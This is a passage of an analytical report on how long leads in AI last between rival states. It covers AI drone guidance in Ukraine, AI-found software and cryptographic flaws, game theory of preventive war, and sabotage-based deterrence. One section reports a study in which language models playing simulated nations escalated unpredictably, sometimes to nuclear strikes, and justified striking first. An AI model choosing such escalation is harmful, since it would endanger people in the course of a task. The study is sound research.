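All these lags are measured from the day a model became public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases its models immediately, a measured lag of three months is an actual lag of six. Chinese developers also hold models back, though perhaps not for as long. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service 12 days before it released the weights, so measuring from the weights' release slightly overstates its lag.

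CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview allow a rare comparison between a restricted model and public ones. Mythos Preview led the public GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but by only 2 on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on one of the two hacking tests. These scores suggest that the best restricted model in mid-2026 was well ahead of public models in some skills and level with them in others. They don't rule out a larger lead in models that companies show to nobody.

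Tests that have become too easy can also make followers seem to have caught up when they haven't. On a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares open and closed models era by era, using tests that were hard at the time. Interconnects describes closed models as continually making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". An index of last year's tasks would leave out much of this progress.

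The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On 3 December, Ergo trailed by 45 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31, so Ergo was about one and a half times as far behind in points, though almost twice as far behind in days. Ergo was six months behind, and more than two-thirds of its gap in points had opened up in the last three of those months. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a rival four months behind trails by as much progress as a rival eight months behind did before.

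## Case reports from the war in Ukraine and from cyber operations

Even a lead of four months is dangerous if the leader can do a lot of damage in that time. Reports from Ukraine and from cyber operations suggest how much an improvement in AI changes results and how quickly the other side responds. AI guidance seems to have multiplied the hit rates of some drones, but Russia has fielded similar drones, and countermeasures usually appear within weeks or months. Gains in hacking and codebreaking have come more suddenly, and outsiders can see much less of them.

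### How pixel lock gets past a jammer

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and steering commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy can jam them by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. These jammers cut the link during the drone's final approach, when the pilot needs it most.

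In terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone steers the final approach. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch, and the software marks the target with a box. It then searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the target and steers towards it. Engineers call this pixel lock. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100.

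Once a drone has locked onto its target, it no longer needs a signal from its pilot, so jamming doesn't stop it. But the pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammed area, which creates a threshold in lock-on range. If a jammer works out to 250 metres, software that locks on from 200 metres is little help, but extending its range to 300 metres defeats the jammer. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law's current drone flies the last 500 metres by itself, and CSIS describes another Ukrainian system that locks on from a kilometre away.

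A defender can use a stronger jammer, but radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance. Extending the protected radius from 250 to 500 metres takes about four times the power, and a one-kilometre radius takes about 16 times the original power. Some drones also have a cruise control that holds their height, speed and direction while they cross a jammed area. The defender can still try to shoot the drone down, though the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* notes that such a small object is hard to hit.

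### What happened to hit rates

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these estimates, though some of the interviewees sell guidance systems.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the hit rate assumed without AI. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, starts from that range and puts the rate with AI at about 80 per cent. That is a gain of 1.6 to 2.7 times, compared with the 3.5 to 8 times implied by CSIS's before-and-after figures. Much of what the software adds may be skill that the best pilots already have. That is still valuable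 to an army short of pilots, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The systems in the CSIS study could reliably reach a tank but not its weakest point.

Some manufacturers claim far larger gains. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Because a hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, a drone that already hits 15 per cent of the time can become at most about seven times as accurate. The rest of the gain would have to come from something else, such as one soldier controlling many drones. After a fivefold improvement from 15 to 75 per cent, the hit rate can rise by only another third.

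The software's effect on the war as a whole depends on how many drones have it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, when it was building nearly 2 million drones a year. If the 10,000 hit 75 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent, the average hit rate rose from 15 to 15.3 per cent. Building 2 per cent more ordinary drones would have produced as many hits.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. According to the article, this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet makes only 2.5 times as many hits. Any further increase would have to come from more drones or more damage per hit.

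Adoption of AI drones took time. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found only limited AI in the drones of either side. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described heavy attacks by autonomous drones on Russian supply lines in July 2026. Ukraine had started buying such drones in quantity about two years before this change, which looked sudden from the front.

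### How long an advantage lasts

According to CEPA, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Kirichenko put the usual cycle at a few months and the shortest at a few weeks. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. These are experts' judgements, and the experts probably weren't all timing the same thing. Retuning a jammer, for example, should take less time than developing and mass-producing a new drone. As long as Russia's delay in following Ukrainian innovations doesn't lengthen, Russia stays behind but the gap doesn't grow.

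Russia now also has AI drones. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed (an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone) with a camera and an AI module was on 19 June 2025. That was six to 18 months after Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI drones, depending on when in 2024 the purchases started. The real lag may have been shorter, because Frontliner also reports that Russian drones had simpler AI modules before 2025. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets.

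Some of the better evidence comes from wreckage. In July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, reports that analysis of the debris showed the drone had chosen its target with an AI system. An army has less reason to exaggerate its enemy's technology than a manufacturer has to exaggerate its own, although Ukraine benefits when its allies take the Russian threat seriously.

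CSIS found that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the onboard software much slower to copy. This reverses the usual pattern, in which algorithms are easier to copy than weapons. Ukraine can install its software on another drone at almost no cost, while Russia may get no useful software from a captured one. But Russia doesn't need Ukraine's code to build something similar. One company in the CSIS study trained its target recognition on open-source data, and Ukrainian engineers rely heavily on open-source vision software that Russian engineers can also download.

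A rival can also solve the same problem without AI, as Russia did with fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian engineers build them too (Wiggins, 2026). In March 2026, a Ukrainian maker of fibre-optic drones won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition by a significant margin, according to *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026).

Much of Russia's adaptation likewise consists of changes to hardware. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* attributes the success of the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, to how quickly Russia reworks the drone's parts. Factories run competing design programmes in parallel and use commercial electronics from China.

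A short-lived advantage can do lasting damage. According to Defense.info, Russia's delayed responses made possible Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged an estimated 13 to 41 strategic aircraft in June 2025. Russia could improve its defences within months, but replacing bombers that are no longer in production is much harder. However, Ukraine had smuggled the drones close to the airfields in trucks, so secrecy probably mattered more than software.

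### Two archives of battlefield video

Ukraine's clearest advantage in data is Avengers AI Labs, a defence ministry platform on which approved companies train and test models. It holds about 5 million annotated images and video frames of targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Many of the images and frames come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. According to the ministry, systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

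The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret. It presumably covers only targets that someone eventually recorded, since nobody can count those that both people and software missed. The figure also doesn't show how many of the targets human analysts would have found without the software, or how many Ukraine destroyed.

The 5 million frames may contain less variety than one would expect from a dataset that size. When Ukraine opened its data to allies in March 2026, its then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described millions of images from tens of thousands of combat flights (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)). If the 5 million frames came from that many flights, each flight supplied roughly 50 to 500, and many of those probably look alike. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers also have to retrain their models frequently because Russian forces keep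 changing their decoys and camouflage.

In August 2026, Britain signed an agreement that made it the first foreign partner with access to the platform. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that up to a dozen British companies can train models on the data, but only inside a secure system that prevents them from downloading it. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect its troops. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that the ban on downloads gives Ukraine lasting leverage, because a partner that leaves loses access to all data collected afterwards. Data that is easy to copy can therefore remain scarce if its owner controls access.

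There is little evidence yet of what Britain has gained from the partnership. Its first technology is meant to protect a British defence site from protesters and spies, a very different task from recognising camouflaged tanks.

Russia announced a similar platform in October 2026. According to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), it gives drone developers access to processed video from FPV and other drones, and more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its report relies on a defence ministry statement that doesn't include the number of images or any results. The ministry has an interest in appearing to match Ukraine. Ukraine's ministry isn't neutral either, since it wants to keep its allies interested in the war.

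Still, Russia plausibly has a large archive, because its forces also fly huge numbers of drones. The announcement came seven months after Fedorov's, but Russia may have started collecting much earlier. If its archive were half the size of Ukraine's and equally varied, and returns diminished as they did for ships, its models would make only about 15 to 20 per cent more errors than Ukraine's. Each army also keeps recording the other, so neither can cut off its rival's supply of new data without stopping the rival's flights.

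### Other explanations for Ukraine's results

Drone production grew while the software improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ukraine launched about 11,500 long-range drones and missiles in June 2026, 2.5 times as many as in April, according to the journalist David Axe (2026). He thinks Russia might be intercepting about 90 per cent of them. If that rate was the same in both months, the number that got through rose from about 460 to 1,150 without any improvement in the weapons.

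Success rates can also fall and recover for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported that the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, might be regaining some of its effectiveness after a "long and steep decline". Anyone who compared only the drone's results before and after a software update could mistake such a recovery for the update's effect.

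Better organisation is another possible explanation. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an expert attributes Ukraine's improved defence partly to better use of drones, but much more to how its forces combine them with infantry and artillery. Russian units were also performing worse at the time, which would have made any Ukrainian innovation look more effective.

The published hit rates rely on estimates from people who may be comparing different crews, targets and months. If the best crews get new equipment first, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of guidance, but if commanders save guided drones for the most heavily jammed parts of the front, it understates the benefit. Armies and manufacturers are also more likely to publicise successes than failures. A fair test would give the same crews guided and unguided drones at random, send them against similar targets,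 and count every flight.

A severalfold gain for an ordinary crew under heavy jamming is still believable, because the mechanism is simple and both armies have adopted it. The evidence that AI has changed the course of the war is much weaker. Steckler and Winter-Levy wrote in April 2026 that a large percentage of drone missions still failed because of jamming and other countermeasures.

### Mythos Preview and the backlog of unfixed flaws

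There are no production figures for hacking tools, and the tools often leave no wreckage for an enemy to examine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is one of the few cases outsiders have studied. Anthropic reported that the model could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Epoch AI doesn't sell the model, but it had to rely on public evidence, and Anthropic decided how much of its own evidence to release.

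Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so the leading models would have been expected to reach its level in about November 2026. Rivals made large advances before then. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This and the report on GLM-5.3 that same month suggest that rivals can close much of a lead this large sooner than the trend predicts, though they don't prove that a rival had matched Mythos Preview.

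Anthropic's Glasswing programme gave organisations access to Mythos Preview, but the model's effect on defence depends on whether people fix the flaws it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

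Only about 4 per cent of the flaws were therefore marked as fixed. If all the repairs were made in the seven months after April, fixing the rest at that pace would take 13 years. The outlook is probably better than that, because maintainers may have made repairs that aren't in the ledger and may get faster with AI's help. For now, though, finding more flaws mostly adds to the backlog of repairs, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before anybody fixes them.

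Real attacks show a less dramatic change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought illicit access to other models. The agency found their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agency sees many incidents and does not sell AI models, but it can judge only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a new method might go unnoticed for longer.

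Cheap, familiar attacks can still do a lot of harm because hackers can make more of them, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Defenders can reduce this advantage by fixing a common weakness.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Codebreaking comes closer to the sudden and invisible gain that many analysts fear. Most cryptography that secures the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a faster way to solve one of these problems can weaken every system that relies on it, without building a weapon that a rival could count.

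Mythos Preview had already produced smaller results of this kind in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers used it to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

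Outsiders could check the HAWK result fairly easily. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result, which only makes an attack faster, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

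On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic (2026)). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

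The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so the public can't repeat Green's kind of check. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

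Official accounts differ on how serious the encryption flaws are. In a notice on 2 December, America's National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two accounts. Both could be true if the flaws endanger only some systems, or if exploiting them takes resources that few attackers have.

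In this case a gradual improvement in AI may have had an abrupt effect. A model slightly too weak to find a flaw doesn't help its owner, but a slightly better one may expose many systems at once. This threshold effect doesn't require a jump in the models' mathematical ability.

Because two companies found weaknesses separately, neither can count on having such knowledge to itself for long. But they haven't published exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether one was days or months ahead. Both are American companies with access to enormous amounts of compute, so their close timing is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese developer with far fewer chips could do the same. The announcement itself may help rivals a little, since they now know there are weaknesses to find.

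Anthropic and OpenAI are moving most of their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. That gives them up to seven months from the announcement, about as long as the best open-weight models have recently trailed in hacking. If those models trail by a similar amount in codebreaking, a rival could find the weaknesses while many slower organisations are still exposed.

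If the weaknesses allow an attacker to decrypt messages, a state could still read encrypted traffic it recorded before its rival switched to the new standards. The first state to find a way to decrypt such messages could gain a lot from a lead of a few months, and its rival might never learn about the lead.

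## War games, expert surveys and government statements on a rival's sudden lead

A state that suspects its rival has a secret advantage may act on that suspicion even if it is wrong. Political scientists have long studied how fear of a sudden shift in power can lead to war, mostly with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. Officials and company leaders now talk about AI in similar terms, but their statements are better evidence of what they fear than of whether a lead would last.

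### Why a fast shift in power can start a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should prefer a bargain that reflects who would probably win. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions. He found essentially two reasons rational states might fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain (the commitment problem).

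Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war takes all of it from then on, and war costs each side 10. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10, or 490, to A. But B is about to field an AI system that will cut A's chance to 20 per cent after the first period.

To keep the peace, B can give A all 100 in the first period. After that, B has no reason to give A more than A could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 900 − 10, or 170. Peace is worth at most 270 to A, so A attacks. Both states would do better if B gave A 400 of the remaining 900, since each would then get 500 in total. B would promise this, but A knows that B could break the promise once B was stronger.

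If A's chance of winning falls only to 47 per cent, peace can be worth 100 + 0.47 × 900 − 10, or 513, and A prefers to wait. A prefers to attack only if its chance will fall below about 44 per cent. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance falls by three points every period, it ends at 23 per cent, almost as low as in the first case, but A never has a reason to attack because B can always offer enough in the current period to make up for the next small loss. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) states the general result that if the shift is large and rapid enough, the state that gains power is certain to want to break its promise.

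A gap in AI that widens gradually therefore need not give anyone a motive for war, even if it becomes very wide, but a threshold could create one even if one side stays exactly six months behind the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's reasons, and especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. There are few historical cases to test this. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts this large and rapid "exceedingly rare".

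Making war more destructive doesn't always prevent it. If each side would lose 150 in a war, fighting now is worth only 350 to A. But A's threat to fight later is also weaker, so B can offer less. Peace is then worth only 130 to A, and A still does better by fighting now. If A could bargain harder and leave B with no more than B would get by fighting, peace would be worth 430 to A, and A would wait. The prospect of enormous losses in a nuclear war is therefore most reassuring if the stronger state would share the benefits of avoiding it.

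Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, the winner takes everything for good. A missile strike on a data centre would destroy chips, but the engineers would probably still know how to train the model. A would face the same problem again once B had rebuilt, so a strike would be worth much less to A than the permanent victory in the example.

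### Build-ups that a rival cannot see

In the example, A knows that the shift is coming. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces a paper by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that states usually cause such shifts deliberately, for instance by developing nuclear weapons. If a rival can detect such a programme, the threat of attack deters the state from starting one. If the rival can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

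With the same numbers, A does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that B has a secret programme. Fighting now is worth 490 to A either way. If A doesn't fight and B has no secret programme, the two states split each period equally and A gets 500. If B has one, A gets 50 in the first period and 170 afterwards, for a total of 220. If war costs each side 100, the threshold for attacking rises to about 27 per cent.

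Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a model to find submarines. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for a rival to observe. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which would give the field a century's worth of progress by 2040. Ballistic missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, could become vulnerable long before their planned retirement.

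The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. A state would also have to build sensors and put them in the sea, which takes time and might attract attention. But the rival would get its warning much later than it would from decades of visible research, and might have to guess how far the work had gone.

### What governments say about a lead

The American government has described AI as a race most explicitly in a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. The department expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". It also tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

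The memorandum orders officials to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. This emphasis on fast adoption makes most sense if leads are short. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by four months. If American forces take seven months to adopt a new model and Chinese forces take two, American forces will be using AI a month behind that of Chinese forces.

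The memorandum is less convincing about data. It lists two decades of combat data that "no other military can replicate" as an American advantage, but gives no evidence that the data would help in a future war. Much of the data presumably comes from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The vehicle-recognition networks that Shaya tested did badly in unfamiliar scenery, so data from those wars may be of limited use in a naval war with China. The memorandum also concedes that the advantage is meaningless if developers can't use the data, and it orders officials who refuse to share data to justify the refusal within seven days.

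Other American officials agree that the lead matters but don't say what it consists of. At a summit in September 2025, government and business leaders agreed that the United States must win the AI race, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at the summit that the country needed a "metric for winning".

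Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A month later he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

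This belief has affected policy. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that in May President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed a weaker version. Ferguson fears that the competition between the superpowers is barely under control, and he argues for a détente based on AI arms control.

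Chinese official documents also treat AI as a contest. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. Neither requires a sudden breakthrough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to build AI as capable as people. Such a search could miss secret programmes, which is the problem Debs and Monteiro describe.

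### How much of the lead there is to spend

Dario Amodei (2026) wants the United States to keep its lead in AI but also wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

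Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that under Amodei's proposal, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei opposes slowing further because he fears that if those projects pulled ahead, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained units. He wants to know which capability China would lead in, by how much, for how long, and whether it could deploy the advantage at scale. He also argues that if the United States had an overwhelming lead, China might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before that lead became permanent, which would make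 China state A in the earlier example.

Amodei also has a commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote the essay. A slowdown that applied to everyone might protect Anthropic's position, though it could also reduce its revenue. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls the American lead in compute substantial. But it considers Chinese models "not far behind", which doesn't suggest that an early lead has compounded so far.

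Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a post about Amodei's second essay, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If every American developer lost six weeks and a Chinese developer four months behind lost none, the gap would shrink by about a third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

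Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the American lead is far too short for this strategy, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

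In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the US lead of a few months in research less important than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, the American developer could work at just over half its maximum speed and still keep up.

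Parrack adds that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, or steal their weights or the methods behind them. Chips would then be the more lasting part of the American advantage. Like battleships, they take time to build, and a rival can at least estimate their number. This is evidence for divergence through unequal resources, which doesn't require small improvements in software to compound.

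### What interviews and war games can show

Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly focused on when AI will reach particular abilities, and much less on how long a leader would stay ahead. Interviews come closer to the second question. Pruet and colleagues spoke with senior figures in American national security, none of whom was confident of predicting the future. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought that a country that was first to turn AI into advances such as fusion power, and did so quietly, could own the world's economy. The researcher Neil Thompson expected new places all over the world to start producing innovations, which could also upset the balance of power but would not leave one leader in control.

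Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. His view fits the history of the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented and other navies used better. The interviewees are well placed to judge military organisations but have less direct knowledge of whether AI research will accelerate. They were also a small group chosen by an AI company, so their answers don't show how common each view is among experts.

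War games let researchers watch people or models make decisions under pressure. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies that develop advanced AI. Facilitators of 43 games over four years reported that races were destabilising and that players often made international agreements that proved hard to sustain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change who led. These observations about behaviour are useful, but a sudden lead in the game is not evidence that one would occur in reality, because the designers decide how AI develops in the game.

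Language models have also played such games. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of eight fictional nations, loosely based on real countries. Each game lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. One version began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack and the third with no conflict.

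All five models tested escalated in some form, even when the game began peacefully. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. Some models produced justifications based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The same model controlled all eight nations in each game, so a tendency to arm would appear on every side at once. The researchers warn that their instructions probably affected the models' behavior. They also fixed in advance how much each action would change a nation's military strength, economy and other attributes, so the experiment tested whether the models would race but not whether racing would put one nation further and further ahead.

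Max Lamparth, one of the researchers, later led a study comparing language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar but differed considerably in individual actions. Even if newer models chose less aggressive actions than either group, a game in which players choose from a list of actions would leave out much of what restrains real governments.

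### Deterring a breakout with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to stop a rival from pulling far ahead in AI without racing it or fighting a full-scale war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their plan, mutual assured AI malfunction, is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligent AI, its rivals would threaten to wreck the project. They would start with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort.

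Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the proposal seriously because even temporary deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe. But they doubt that deterrence could last. Sabotage can delay work at a particular data centre, but algorithms and chips continue to improve elsewhere. Eventually a state might not need a large data centre to surpass today's most advanced AI.

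The earlier example shows why cheaper AI makes deterrence harder. A successful secret programme raises B's total by 280, from 500 to 780. Suppose the programme costs 100 and brings nothing if A sabotages it. B then has reason to start only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 36 per cent, so to deter B, A must be able to stop at least 64 per cent of such programmes. If better methods cut the cost to a sixth within a year, A must be able to stop 94 per cent.

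Sabotage may become harder. A well-funded project could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a government would be left with only the threat of missiles. It might then risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre where it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model.

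Parrack advises protecting American developers from Chinese spies. Stronger security would make the American lead harder to steal, but it would also weaken China's threat to sabotage an American breakout, which would make China harder to reassure.

The threat also works only if each government believes that the other considers a breakout extremely dangerous or decisive, and would therefore act. Nuclear deterrence had a similar problem, but AI changes faster, so the two sides would have to keep agreeing on which projects were too advanced. If their response windows shrank as compute accumulated, as in Gan's model, they would also have less time to check a suspicion before acting.

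Another objection is that the rivalry could encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their enemies, which might make the systems harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway. They accept that deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation, but so could a race, and they don't claim to know which is more dangerous.

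### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue against the view that a state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing assume that AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage. On that assumption, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows the value to one state of each combination of choices, first as supporters of racing see it and then after their critics' two corrections. The order of the values matters more than their size.

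| | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of a race included | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a decisive lead also less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

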